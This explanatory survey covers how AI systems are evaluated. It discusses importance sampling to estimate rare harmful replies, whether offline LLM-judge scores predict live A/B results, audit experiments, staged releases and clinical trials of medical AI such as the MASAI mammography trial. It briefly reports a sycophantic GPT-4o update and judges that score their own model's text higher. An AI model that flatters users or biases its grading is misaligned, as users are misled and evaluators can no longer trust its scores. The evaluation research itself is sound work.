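Researchers can search more efficiently by choosing conversations that are more likely to go wrong. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find conversations that are especially useful for safety evaluation. A sample chosen this way doesn't represent ordinary use, so researchers have to weight the results to estimate how often problems occur in live use.

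A similar method deals with harmful replies that a model gives only occasionally to the same prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses *importance sampling*, in which researchers deliberately draw replies from a distribution where harmful ones are more common. If *p*(*y*) is the probability that the real model gives reply *y*, and *q*(*y*) is its probability under the other distribution, then:

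$$P(\text{harm}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,\mathbf{1}[y\text{ is harmful}]\right]$$

This is the same weighting as in off-policy evaluation, except that researchers can choose the rule that produces the data. The weights can still become extremely large if the two distributions differ too much. Pernice and Aranguri limit the difference in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* by mixing the model with a version of itself that has had less safety training. On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, they estimated the frequency of rare harmful behaviours with a thirtieth of the samples ordinary testing would need.

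Even a gain that large helps only if the prompts include the situation in which the failure occurs. Williams and colleagues point out that if a new capability introduces a danger that old conversations don't trigger, a larger or better-chosen sample won't be enough. They recommend that developers also use adversarial tests, in which people or other models create situations that no user has tried yet.

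## Does a better offline score predict a better live result?

Developers also use offline scores to decide which changes to release. Suppose a team rewrites the prompt of a customer-support assistant, and a language-model judge now passes 65% of its test replies, up from 63%. The team wants to know whether more customers will get their problems solved. If past gains of this size had nearly always led to better live results, the team could release the change without waiting for an A/B test. In an October 2026 paper, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Mårten Schultzberg of Spotify works out what the team would need to know before doing that.

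### Four claims about one score

Teams often defend an offline score by showing that it is valid, but they can mean four different things by that.

| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The judge agrees with people about single replies | People and the judge grade the same replies |
| The score ranks models as people do | A benchmark and people's preferences cover the same models |
| The score explains a change's effect within one experiment | Scores and outcomes for the same users in that experiment |
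| Gains in the score predict live gains across many changes | Offline and live results for each of many past changes |

A team deciding whether to make a change wants to know how it will affect users, so only evidence that offline score gains predict live gains can justify skipping the A/B test.

Even if a judge agrees closely with people, its scores may not predict live results. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that grades search results at LinkedIn. For people search, its agreement with experts was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.83 among the experts themselves. The judge therefore applies LinkedIn's idea of a good match almost as consistently as the experts do, but this doesn't show that members will use LinkedIn more when the matches improve.

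Benchmark rankings usually compare models that differ a lot in ability. A benchmark could rank a weak, an average and a strong model correctly and still be useless for predicting the effect of a new prompt.

A score can explain the live result within one experiment without predicting the results of other changes, and a team can easily confuse the two. Suppose a change makes the assistant's replies more detailed, which raises their scores, and customers who get higher-scoring replies solve more problems. The next change also raises scores by adding detail, but the replies become tedious and more customers give up. The score could fully explain the effect on customers in each experiment. But a higher score led to a better result in the first and a worse one in the second, so the team can't use it to predict the effect of a third change. Schultzberg proves that this can happen, and that score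 gains can match live gains for every change even if the score doesn't explain the effect within any single experiment.

Medical researchers face this problem with *surrogate outcomes*, measurements such as a biomarker that they use in place of survival. Patients with better biomarker readings may live longer, but a treatment that improves the readings may not extend life. Researchers therefore compare a treatment's effect on the biomarker with its effect on survival across many trials. They call the relation between the two effects *trial-level surrogacy*, and Schultzberg uses the same term for the relation between offline and live effects.

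### How noise hides a real relation

To measure how well offline results predict live ones, a team needs a log of past changes that were tested both ways. Let *R*² be the share of the variation in true live effects that a straight line based on the true offline effects would explain. The team can only estimate these effects, because its offline test has a limited number of tasks and its A/B tests a limited number of users.

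In Schultzberg's main example, the true offline effects of different changes have a variance of 4 (in squared percentage points), and measurement noise adds 1. Real differences therefore make up 0.8 of the variance that the team observes. Live effects are much smaller, with a true variance of 0.09, and noise adds another 0.09, so only half of the observed variance is real. If the true *R*² is 0.6, the team will see:

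$$R^2_{observed} = \frac{4}{4+1}\times\frac{0.09}{0.09+0.09}\times 0.6 = 0.8\times 0.5\times 0.6 = 0.24$$

A team that got an estimate of 0.24 might give up on a useful score. Since the team knows roughly how precise each test was, it can correct the estimate by subtracting the noise from the observed variances. Schultzberg simulated logs of 200 past changes with a true *R*² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation. The uncorrected estimates were too low by 0.37 on average, and the corrected ones were too high by 0.03. But a single corrected estimate was typically off by about 0.17, so the estimate is rough even with 200 changes.

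### Ship, test or kill

Once a team knows the relation, it can calculate the risk of releasing a new change. If *x* is the change's observed offline gain, and the true effects follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, the expected live effect is:

$$m(x) = \mu_Y + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\tau_S,\tau_Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tau_S)+\sigma_S^2}\,(x-\mu_S) \approx 0.05 + 0.093\,(x-0.5)$$

Here τ<sub>S</sub> and τ<sub>Y</sub> are the true offline and live effects, μ<sub>S</sub> and μ<sub>Y</sub> are their averages over past changes, and σ<sub>S</sub>² is the noise in the new offline result. The numbers come from the same example, in which the actual live effect varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points.

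An offline gain of 2 points, like the support team's, predicts a live gain of 0.19 points, with about a 19% chance that the change does nothing or makes things worse. If the team accepts a risk of at most 10%, it can release a change without a test only when the offline gain is at least 2.94 points. By the same reasoning, it can drop a change without a test when the offline score falls by at least 3.02 points. It runs an A/B test on everything in between. Schultzberg calls these three decisions ship, kill and test.

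The rule saves more tests when the relation is stronger. These figures keep the rest of the example and the 10% limit the same.

| True *R*² | Offline gain needed to ship | Shipped | Killed | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 3% | under 1% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27% | 16% | 57% |

Even with an *R*² of 0.9, which would be remarkable for a real product, more than half the changes would still need a live test. A more precise offline test also helps. With an *R*² of 0.6, halving its noise lowers the threshold for shipping from 2.94 to 2.36 points.

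The rule's guarantee holds only if the next change is like the past ones. Suppose a log contains prompt edits, which on average lower both the offline score and the live result by 3 points, and model upgrades, which on average raise both by 3. Within each group, the offline score does not predict the live result, and both have a standard deviation of 1 point. The combined log still has an *R*² of 0.81, because the score distinguishes upgrades from edits, which the team could do without it. Schultzberg therefore wants teams to define their kinds of change in advance and estimate the relation separately for each. Each estimate then uses fewer past changes, and a team may not recognise every group. In one simulation, a fifth of the changes came from a hidden group with a weaker relation, and 26% of the changes shipped under the rule had no benefit or did harm, despite the 10% limit.

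### When the grader treats the versions differently

So far, the errors in the offline score have been random, but a judge can also make systematic errors. If it makes them equally often on both versions, the measured gain shrinks, but the better version still scores higher. If it makes them more often on one version, the worse version can score higher.

Suppose the true share of good replies rises from 63% to 65%. The judge passes 90% of the old version's good replies and wrongly passes 5% of its bad ones. The new version writes in a slightly different style, and the judge passes only 87% of its good replies:

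$$\text{old: } 0.90\times 63\% + 0.05\times 37\% = 58.55\%$$

$$\text{new: } 0.87\times 65\% + 0.05\times 35\% = 58.30\%$$

A real improvement of 2 points now looks like a loss of 0.25. The reverse can happen too, because some language models give higher scores to their own text. If a team switched its assistant to the model it also uses as a judge, the score might rise without any improvement that customers would notice.

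People have to grade a sample of replies from both versions to find such errors. Overall agreement between the judge and people can be high despite them, because a 3-point difference between versions barely affects it.

### A test on news headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on the Upworthy Research Archive, a public record of A/B tests in which the website Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same article. After filtering, he had 183 headline changes, each from a separate test. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, on whether it clearly told readers what they would get rather than withholding the point to make them click. The live outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

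The relation between offline score and live result was very weak, with a corrected *R*² of 0.023. Noise can't explain this, because it would have reduced the observed value by only about a third. The fitted rule required a gain of 134 points for a headline to skip the live test. That is impossible on a 100-point scale, so the rule sent all 183 changes to an A/B test.

This is a useful test of the method because the offline and live measurements were both fairly precise, and the rule still rejected a score that didn't predict clicks. It is much weaker evidence about language-model products, because the language model only graded the headlines and did not write them, and a click on a headline has little in common with getting a problem solved over several messages. Schultzberg also chose to rate clarity, which is different from getting clicks. A clear headline may even get fewer clicks if it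 tells readers enough that they don't need the article. A rating of how tempting each headline was might have predicted clicks better. Schultzberg also split the changes into ten kinds, but with only 9 to 27 of each, he could neither establish nor rule out a relation for any one kind.

### Results from search and recommendation

Some companies that run search and recommendation systems report close agreement between offline and live results. At Amazon, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) studied 36 offline metrics in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* They found that offline and live results agreed on which of two ranking models was better up to 97% of the time.

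*Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much viewing Netflix would lose if it removed a row of titles from its homepage. The method uses logs in which the system chose some content at random with known probabilities, and weights the results much as off-policy evaluation does. In 11 A/B tests, Netflix removed rows and measured the loss in engagement. The offline estimates explained 82% of the variation in these losses.

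With only 11 tests, a rough 95% interval for that figure runs from about 45% to 95%. Guo and colleagues also tried several estimators before choosing one, which may have made the agreement look better than it would be on new tests. The method estimates the value of rows that viewers have already seen, but a new ranking model may show people things that the logs don't cover.

Whether an offline score predicts live results can also depend on which result a company cares about. For *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) built a recommender for the German online shop OTTO with an adjustable balance between clicks and orders. They gave five random groups of shoppers different settings and collected about 26.5 million impressions (single showings of a recommendation). Their offline metric, Recall@20, measures how often the next item a shopper clicked was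 among the model's top 20. A 1% higher Recall@20 went with a 0.9% higher click rate but a 0.2% lower rate of purchases per click, though the shop still sold more units overall.

The large number of impressions makes the results for each setting precise, but there were only five settings of one model. The relation might not hold for a new model or a different kind of change. It can also differ between outcomes. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) reports that offline tests predicted clicks in past A/B tests very well but were not good at predicting saves, the outcome that mattered most to the team.

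Other parts of a system can also weaken the relation between offline scores and live results. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) describes a system that collects candidate ads by several parallel routes and then narrows them down. Offline metrics for the narrowing stage generally correlated better with revenue than those for the collecting stage, where each route had less influence on the final result.

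In an ad auction, a more accurate model can reduce the total value of the ads shown. Malmir, Nassif and colleagues (2026) explain in *Impression Share Prediction* how this could happen at Meta, where ads with different goals, such as clicks or video views, compete for the same space. If a new model doubles the predicted probability for every ad in one category, the AUROC within that category stays the same, but those ads win more auctions and displace others that may be worth more.

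Malmir and colleagues tried to forecast such shifts. The closest they could get to a forecast before release was a forecast for new models in their first hour of live use. For that hour, a simple method was 20.5% worse than always predicting the average shares, and a second method, which also used the previous two hours of auction data, was 22% better.

A live metric can also miss a problem that an offline judge finds. Le and colleagues describe an incident at LinkedIn in which the rate of poor search matches rose by 40% in a week, while their closest measure of user behaviour barely changed. In two A/B tests of better job-search matching, poor matches fell by 28.9% and 50.9%, but daily users rose by almost the same amount in both, 0.12% and 0.13%. These results suggest that a much larger gain in relevance may not bring many more users, though two tests are too few to establish a relation.

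### Results from conversational assistants

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares ten versions of an assistant that answers card-delivery questions at the bank Nubank with the older assistant they were replacing. The paper measures live quality with a satisfaction score based on how likely customers said they were to recommend the service. Versions with fewer failures in offline tests, as scored by language-model judges, had higher satisfaction in A/B tests. Two of the best versions had failure rates 20 to 25 points lower than the old assistant's and satisfaction about 37 points higher. One version that barely improved offline also barely improved in live use.

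The old assistant was easy to beat because it could search a knowledge base or pass the customer to a person but couldn't look up or replace a card. The results show that the judges could recognise large improvements, but they are weaker evidence that the judges could pick the better of two good versions. The team also used the judges' scores to exclude unpromising versions, so there are no live results to check those decisions against.

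Results from Nubank's other assistants show why the relationship between offline scores and live results in one product may not hold in another. For debt management, judged failures fell by only 3.5 points, but satisfaction rose by 40. For questions about credit limits, two kinds of failure fell by 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5. The judges used different criteria for each product, so a one-point drop in failures was not equivalent in the two products.

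Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, report a harder test on an assistant at Meta. They trained a classifier to predict whether a user would come back within six hours of a conversation, then used it to score each new version's replies to 4,832 stored examples. A formula combined this score with three other features, including whether the capability tier of the new version's model was higher than, lower than or equal to that of the current one. The researchers froze the formula and tested it on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. They made every offline prediction before the live test began, but decided afterwards how to analyse the results.

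The live outcome was engagement over seven days. The classifier and the formula could each output "better" or "worse", or abstain if the difference was too uncertain.

| Comparisons | Clear live effects | Method | Right direction | Wrong direction | Call made, but no clear live effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tiers (35) | 35 | Classifier alone | 1 | 31 | 0 |
| | | Formula | 33 | 0 | 0 |
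| Same tier (78) | 33 | Classifier alone | 23 | 0 | 17 |
| | | Formula | 25 | 0 | 17 |

The classifier alone gave misleading comparisons between models from different tiers. The formula corrected this mainly by using the tier as a feature. When the researchers removed that feature in an earlier batch of experiments, the wrong predictions returned. The formula's success across tiers is therefore stronger evidence that it had learned how users respond to a change of tier than that it could judge a particular new model's replies.

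Within a tier, the formula made only two more correct calls than the classifier, too small a difference to establish an improvement. This matters because the team mainly uses the formula to choose between training checkpoints and system prompts, and those comparisons usually involve models from the same tier. Still, the formula found 25 of the 33 clear within-tier effects and never got the direction wrong. That is good enough to help decide which versions to test first, as Li and colleagues recommend, but they do not recommend using it to release a version without a test.

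Many offline evaluators may be much worse at predicting engagement. Li and colleagues scored evaluators on another set of 157 comparisons using F1, which combines the share of calls that are right with the share of clear effects found. A calibrated version of their method scored 72%, while five other evaluators in use at the company scored between 0% and 47%. Some of the five may have been built to measure reply quality rather than whether people come back. Li and colleagues warn that engagement differs from user welfare, since someone might return within six hours because the first answer didn't work.

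### Changes that leave no live result

These published results are a selected sample. A change usually gets an A/B test only if it did well offline, so companies rarely learn about changes that looked bad offline but would have helped users. Companies also have more reason to publish successes than failures. For example, *AutoLR* (2026), which describes a system that automates research on recommenders, reports nine production launch reviews, all with positive live results. Its records don't link each offline result to its live result, so readers can't tell how well the offline scores predicted the gains, or how many other candidates failed.

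Selection usually makes the relation between offline and live results look weaker because it narrows the range of offline scores. But Schultzberg shows that correcting for noise after selection can make the relation look stronger than it is. In one example, the true *R*² is 0.6, and the log includes only changes with above-average offline results. The remaining variation in offline scores is smaller than the noise that the correction subtracts, and the corrected *R*² comes out as 1. A team could avoid this error if it knew exactly how it chose the changes to test, but many teams chose informally and kept no record.

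Once a team starts using the ship, test or kill rule, it no longer gets live results for the changes it ships or kills without a test, much as a lender gets no repayment records from the people it rejects. If the relation between offline scores and live results changes for large offline gains, the remaining A/B tests may barely show it.

This could easily happen if developers learned what the judge scores highly. Schultzberg simulated a team that considers 150 changes per period. From the seventh period on, true offline gains above 2 points bring less and less live benefit and eventually do harm. The team still ships about 19 changes per period without a test, and 31% of them have no benefit or do harm, compared with the promised maximum of 10%. An automatic check on the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs.

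Schultzberg's remedy is *audit experiments*, in which the team runs A/B tests on a random sample of the changes it would have shipped without a test. Because the sample is random, the results represent everything the rule ships. In the main example, those changes should improve the live result by 0.38 points on average, so a much lower average in the audits would be a warning. When the simulated team audited 40% of the changes it shipped, it noticed the problem in 96% of runs, typically within three or four periods, and went back to testing everything. After the relation changed, this cut useless or harmful releases from 59 to 23 per run.

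An audit doesn't have to delay a release, because the team can give most users the new version and keep a small random group on the old one. The team can also audit a smaller share of changes, but it will then take longer to discover a problem. If few changes qualify for release without a test, the team has to audit most of them to learn anything, so the rule saves very little testing. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat product whose developers instead run an A/B test for every model update.

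Auditing the changes that the rule rejects is harder to justify, because some users would get a version that the team expects to be worse. But without those audits, the team would not find out if it was rejecting good changes.

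## What do silent runs, staged releases and randomised trials each show?

When stored data can't show whether a system helps, a team has to test it on live inputs. Test designs differ in who sees the system's output and in what the team randomises.

| Design | Who sees the output | What chance decides | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Evaluators only | Nothing | Accuracy on live inputs |
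| Small staged release | A few users, then more | Often nothing | Common or obvious failures in use |
| Before-and-after comparison | Everyone, from a start date | Nothing | Whether outcomes changed when the system arrived |
| A/B test | One group of users | Which users get the new version | Its effect on individual users |
| Cluster trial | Everyone in some wards or teams | Which wards or teams get it | Its effect on whole groups |
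| Stepped rollout | One group after another, until all have it | The order in which groups start | Its effect, if the analysis allows for changes over time |

### Silent runs and small releases

A silent run can reveal faults in the data feed, as Stanford's run of 12 blood-test models did, but not how people will respond to the output. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, doctors with access to it scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. A silent run of GPT-4 would have measured something like the 92%, because no doctors would have been using its output.

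Evaluators can also hide the AI's output from the people who make the first judgement and use it only afterwards. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Cases with an AI risk score above a set threshold went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged them. Every woman got all three readings, so the researchers could compare the methods on the same women without randomisation. But radiologists might read differently if they see a score first, and this design can't show how.

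In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to perhaps 1% of users, watches for failures and complaints, and then either widens the release or withdraws it. If the first users are employees or volunteers, their experience may not be typical. If the developer picks them at random, the release is also an A/B test, though usually a small one.

A small release says little about rare failures. Suppose 5,000 people use the new version and nobody has a serious problem. The highest failure rate *p* that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, follows from the chance of seeing no failures:

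$$(1-p)^{5000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{5000} = 0.06\%$$

Among 500 million users, a rate of 0.06% would mean 300,000 people with a serious problem.

Each stage also has to last long enough for problems to appear. OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. A release spread over two weeks would have reached fewer people by then, but with fewer users, the warning signs might have taken longer to show.

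### Before-and-after comparisons

A before-and-after comparison, like the one at RWJBarnabas Health, can mislead even when nothing else changed. Suppose a hospital's death rate varies by chance around 5.0%, and the hospital buys an alert after a bad year at 5.5%. The next year's rate will probably be closer to 5.0% even if the alert does nothing.

Comparing the change at places that adopt a system with the change at similar places that don't helps to estimate the system's effect. If the death rate falls from 5.0% to 4.4% in hospitals that install an alert and from 5.1% to 4.8% in hospitals that don't, the estimated effect is a fall of 0.3 percentage points rather than 0.6. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that death rates in the two sets of hospitals would have changed by the same amount without the alert.

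*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used this method to study 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but software output rose by less. With AI agents, colleagues took longer to review code and sent more of it back for revision. The firms chose when to adopt, so the comparison could be wrong if, for example, firms adopted the tools just as they were expanding.

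A before-and-after comparison can raise a question that a trial of the tool would miss. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who had begun routinely using AI during colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The doctors may have lost some of their skill, or the patients examined without AI may have been different by then. Sánchez treats the result as a hypothesis to test.

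### Randomising patients, wards or start dates

A trial that randomises individual users or patients, as an A/B test does, often has to be very large. Suppose an alert lowers the share of patients who die from 5.0% to 4.5%. Evaluators want an 80% chance of detecting this (80% *power*), using the usual 5% limit on false positives. The number of patients they need in each group is approximately:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85\times(0.0475+0.0430)}{0.005^2} \approx 28{,}400$$

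The 1.96 comes from the limit on false positives and the 0.84 from the power. Deaths come in whole numbers, and a common correction for this raises the result to about 29,000 patients per group, or 58,000 in all. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, so detecting a fall from 5.0% to 4.75% would take about 116,000 per group.

Evaluators can spoil a large test by checking it repeatedly and stopping as soon as the difference looks significant. With ten evenly spaced checks, a version that makes no difference has about a 19% chance of looking significant in at least one of them, compared with 5% for a single check. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing the length of the test in advance or using a stricter significance threshold at each check.

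In a cluster trial, chance assigns whole wards, clinics or teams. This suits an alert that changes how a ward works, but it takes more patients, because patients on the same ward share staff and habits. If each ward has *m* patients and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two patients on the same ward, the trial needs more patients by a factor of:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 500 patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 6, so the trial above would need about 170,000 patients per group, from 340 wards. Adding wards helps much more than adding patients to the same wards.

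The trial of the CONCERN alert could work with 74 hospital units because the difference it found was so large. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 7,300 per group to detect a fall in deaths from 0.95% to 0.55%. Randomising whole units requires more patients, and CONCERN had roughly 30,000 per group, about 4 times as many.

In a stepped rollout, which medical researchers call a *stepped-wedge trial*, every group eventually gets the system, in random order. This suits a hospital that intends to install an alert everywhere but can't train all its staff at once. Wards that are still waiting show how outcomes are changing without the alert. The analysis has to allow for those changes, because most of the data with the alert come from later months. Moving a struggling ward up the queue undoes the randomisation. Sánchez mentions a stepped-wedge trial of AI for acute stroke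 in four specialised centres. Four centres can start in only 24 orders, so randomising the order does little to even out the differences between them.

### Spillover, novelty and changing models

Random assignment measures a system's effect correctly only if the version one person gets doesn't affect another person's outcome. Evaluators call this effect of one person's version on another's outcome *spillover* or *interference*. Suppose nurses learn from the alerts which early signs matter and look for them in patients without alerts too. If those patients get 40% of the benefit, their death rate falls from 5.0% to 4.8%. The measured effect then shrinks from 0.5 percentage points to 0.3, and the trial needs about 77,000 patients per group instead of 28,400.

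Spillover can also make a system look better than it is. If the emergency team answers alerts first, it may reach the other patients later, and some of them may do worse as a result. In the trial, this would look like a benefit of the alert, but the advantage would disappear once alerts were used for every patient.

The extra code review that Chen and Stratton found could cause a similar problem. A trial that gave AI agents to randomly chosen developers would measure how much more they produced than developers without agents. If the developers without agents had to review the extra code, their work would slow down, and the trial would overstate how much the agents raised the company's output. Randomising whole teams would put most of the benefits and costs in the same group.

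Another problem is that people may respond to a change because it is new (a *novelty effect*). Users might try a chat assistant's new feature often in the first week and rarely by the sixth, so a one-week A/B test would overstate its lasting value. A short test can also understate the value of a tool that people need time to learn. Evaluators can plot the effect against the time since each user first saw the change, or look only at new users, who have no habits from the old version. They can also keep a small random group on the old version after release, as in the audit experiments, to see whether the effect lasts.

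If a provider updates the model halfway through a trial, the result is an average over two systems and may not describe either. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of Transpara, a commercial program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For cancers found between screenings, the shares were practically equal, at 45.0% and 44.5%.

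Evaluators can avoid the problem by freezing the version, but then they may finish with evidence about an outdated product. The largest trial of Transpara, which used the older version, enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026.

### One system in three evaluations

In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one system on stored data, then in a silent run and then in a randomised study. Immune checkpoint inhibitors are cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours, but in up to 40% of patients they also cause harmful immune reactions elsewhere in the body. Doctors often describe these reactions only in written notes, which research staff have to read one by one. The system uses a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to look for six kinds of reaction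 and extract each one's severity, its link to the drug and how certain the doctor was. It costs about two cents per note.

The main measure was F1, which combines *precision*, the share of the system's findings that are right, with *recall*, the share of real cases that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes describe a reaction, and the system finds 80 of them but wrongly flags 30 other notes. Precision is 73% (80/110), recall is 80% (80/100), and F1 is 0.76.

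On 263 stored notes, the system's F1 was 0.92 for detecting current reactions. In a silent run from May to July 2025, it processed 884 new notes, and its F1 was 0.76 for severity, cause and certainty pooled across current and past reactions. The two figures are not directly comparable because they cover different tasks.

Separate scores for cause and certainty allow a closer comparison. For cause, F1 was 0.92 for current reactions and 0.94 for past ones on the stored notes, and 0.77 overall in the silent run. For certainty, the corresponding scores were 0.93, 0.94 and 0.80. Even these drops may be partly due to how the scores were averaged. On the stored notes, Gallifant and colleagues averaged the F1 for the presence of a label with the F1 for its absence. They don't mention this step when defining the silent-run score. In the invented example, F1 for absence is 0.97, so averaging would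 raise the score from 0.76 to 0.87.

The system therefore probably did worse on new notes, but how much worse is uncertain. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in patients, note templates and ways of writing, without separating these causes.

They also tested whether the system saved time, first without a control group. Two research coordinators used it for three months and averaged 161 seconds per note. The estimated time without it was 600 seconds, which suggested the system made them 3.7 times as fast.

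The randomised study gave a smaller figure. Seventeen research staff each reviewed ten notes by hand and ten with the system, and the study randomised the order of the methods and which set of notes went with each. This *crossover* design compares each person with themselves. The median time fell from 428 seconds by hand to 242 with the system, so staff were about 1.8 times as fast with it. The two coordinators had months of practice and different notes, so their speed may have been real, but the 600-second baseline was only an estimate.

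The staff also agreed with each other much more when they used the system. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement about severity rose from 0.22 to 0.85 on one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on the other. Accuracy improved much less. The share of individual severity grades that were correct rose from 80.0% to 84.3%, which was not statistically significant, and the share of notes with every current grade correct rose from 19.4% to 25.9%, which was only just significant. Part of the extra agreement may therefore come from people accepting the same suggestion, whether or not it was right. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say their study could not measure it.

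The randomised study used notes from the stored collection, not from the silent run. If the system makes more mistakes on new notes, staff will have more to correct and might save less time or let more errors through. None of the three evaluations measured whether patients got treatment sooner.

### Mammography

Breast screening has a longer history of such evaluations. In the 1990s, companies began to sell *computer-aided detection*, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. It did well in reader studies, in which radiologists read stored images with and without the marks. It then spread widely in the United States, but later comparisons in everyday screening there found more false alarms and little or no gain in accuracy.

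Reader studies differ from screening in ways that favour such software. Their image sets usually contain a much higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic sees, and the radiologists know that researchers are watching them. If the software puts two false marks on each examination, radiologists in a clinic where 5 of 1,000 women have cancer have to dismiss about 2,000 false marks for the chance of catching one cancer they would have missed. They may start to ignore the marks or call back more healthy women.

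Current AI is far more accurate, but tests on stored images still can't show how radiologists will work with it. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective study of 30,724 Norwegian examinations, in which an AI model had an AUROC of 0.93. The researchers calculated that using the model to select examinations for radiologists could cut reading by about 70% and miss only 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The calculation leaves out any change in the radiologists' behaviour, such as looking more closely at images the AI rated high-risk.

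Sweden's MASAI trial measured how well radiologists and AI performed together. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with the AI system Transpara. In the AI group, two radiologists read the mammograms that received Transpara's top score, and one radiologist read the rest. Transpara also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The women did not know which group they were in.

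| Result | With AI | Standard reading | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. *Interval cancers*, the trial's main outcome, are cancers that doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Specificity* is the share of women without cancer who get a normal screening result.

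*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which show that interval cancers did not become much more common. The researchers had decided beforehand to count the AI method as no worse, or *non-inferior*, if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The upper end of the confidence interval was an increase of 18%, so the method passed narrowly.

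The MASAI trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer, a news site, reports that AI-supported mammography reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The 12% comes from 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. By the formula above, a trial would need about 590,000 women per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, and MASAI had about 53,000.

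The evidence that radiologists found more cancers is stronger, but finding more cancers is not always better for women. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers therefore would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Some of them would have grown dangerous later, and finding them early could save lives. Others might never have caused harm, in which case treating them is *overdiagnosis*. The rise in sensitivity doesn't distinguish the two, because sensitivity here is the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found:

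$$\frac{6.4}{6.4+1.55}\approx 80.5\% \qquad\qquad \frac{5.0}{5.0+1.76}\approx 74\%$$

Any extra cancer found at screening raises this figure, whether or not it was dangerous.

An expert panel argues in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but doctors can also overdiagnose small invasive cancers that grow slowly. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48), though the trial was not designed to test these differences. Sánchez notes that none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

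The panel also cites two studies without random assignment, in which detection rose by 17% and 18% with AI. MASAI found a 29% rise, so in this case the weaker designs were right about the direction of the effect. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening. For a health service short of radiologists, the case for using AI is good even without proof of fewer interval cancers, because the trial showed that it saves a lot of work without raising the false-positive rate.

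### How many medical devices have had such a trial

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to registered trials. They describe these trials as prospective but class four of them as retrospective in their own breakdown. Twelve had posted results. Three (0.2%) had a main outcome that directly concerned patients' health, such as death or serious illness. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but three of the trials.

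One reason for the low numbers is that most devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company doesn't have to run a new clinical trial.

However, the search could easily have missed trials. The researchers found trial registrations through links in the FDA's summaries of the devices. A summary written when a device is authorised can't list a trial that starts later, and some summaries were not available in full. The search also left out unregistered studies and companies' unpublished ones.

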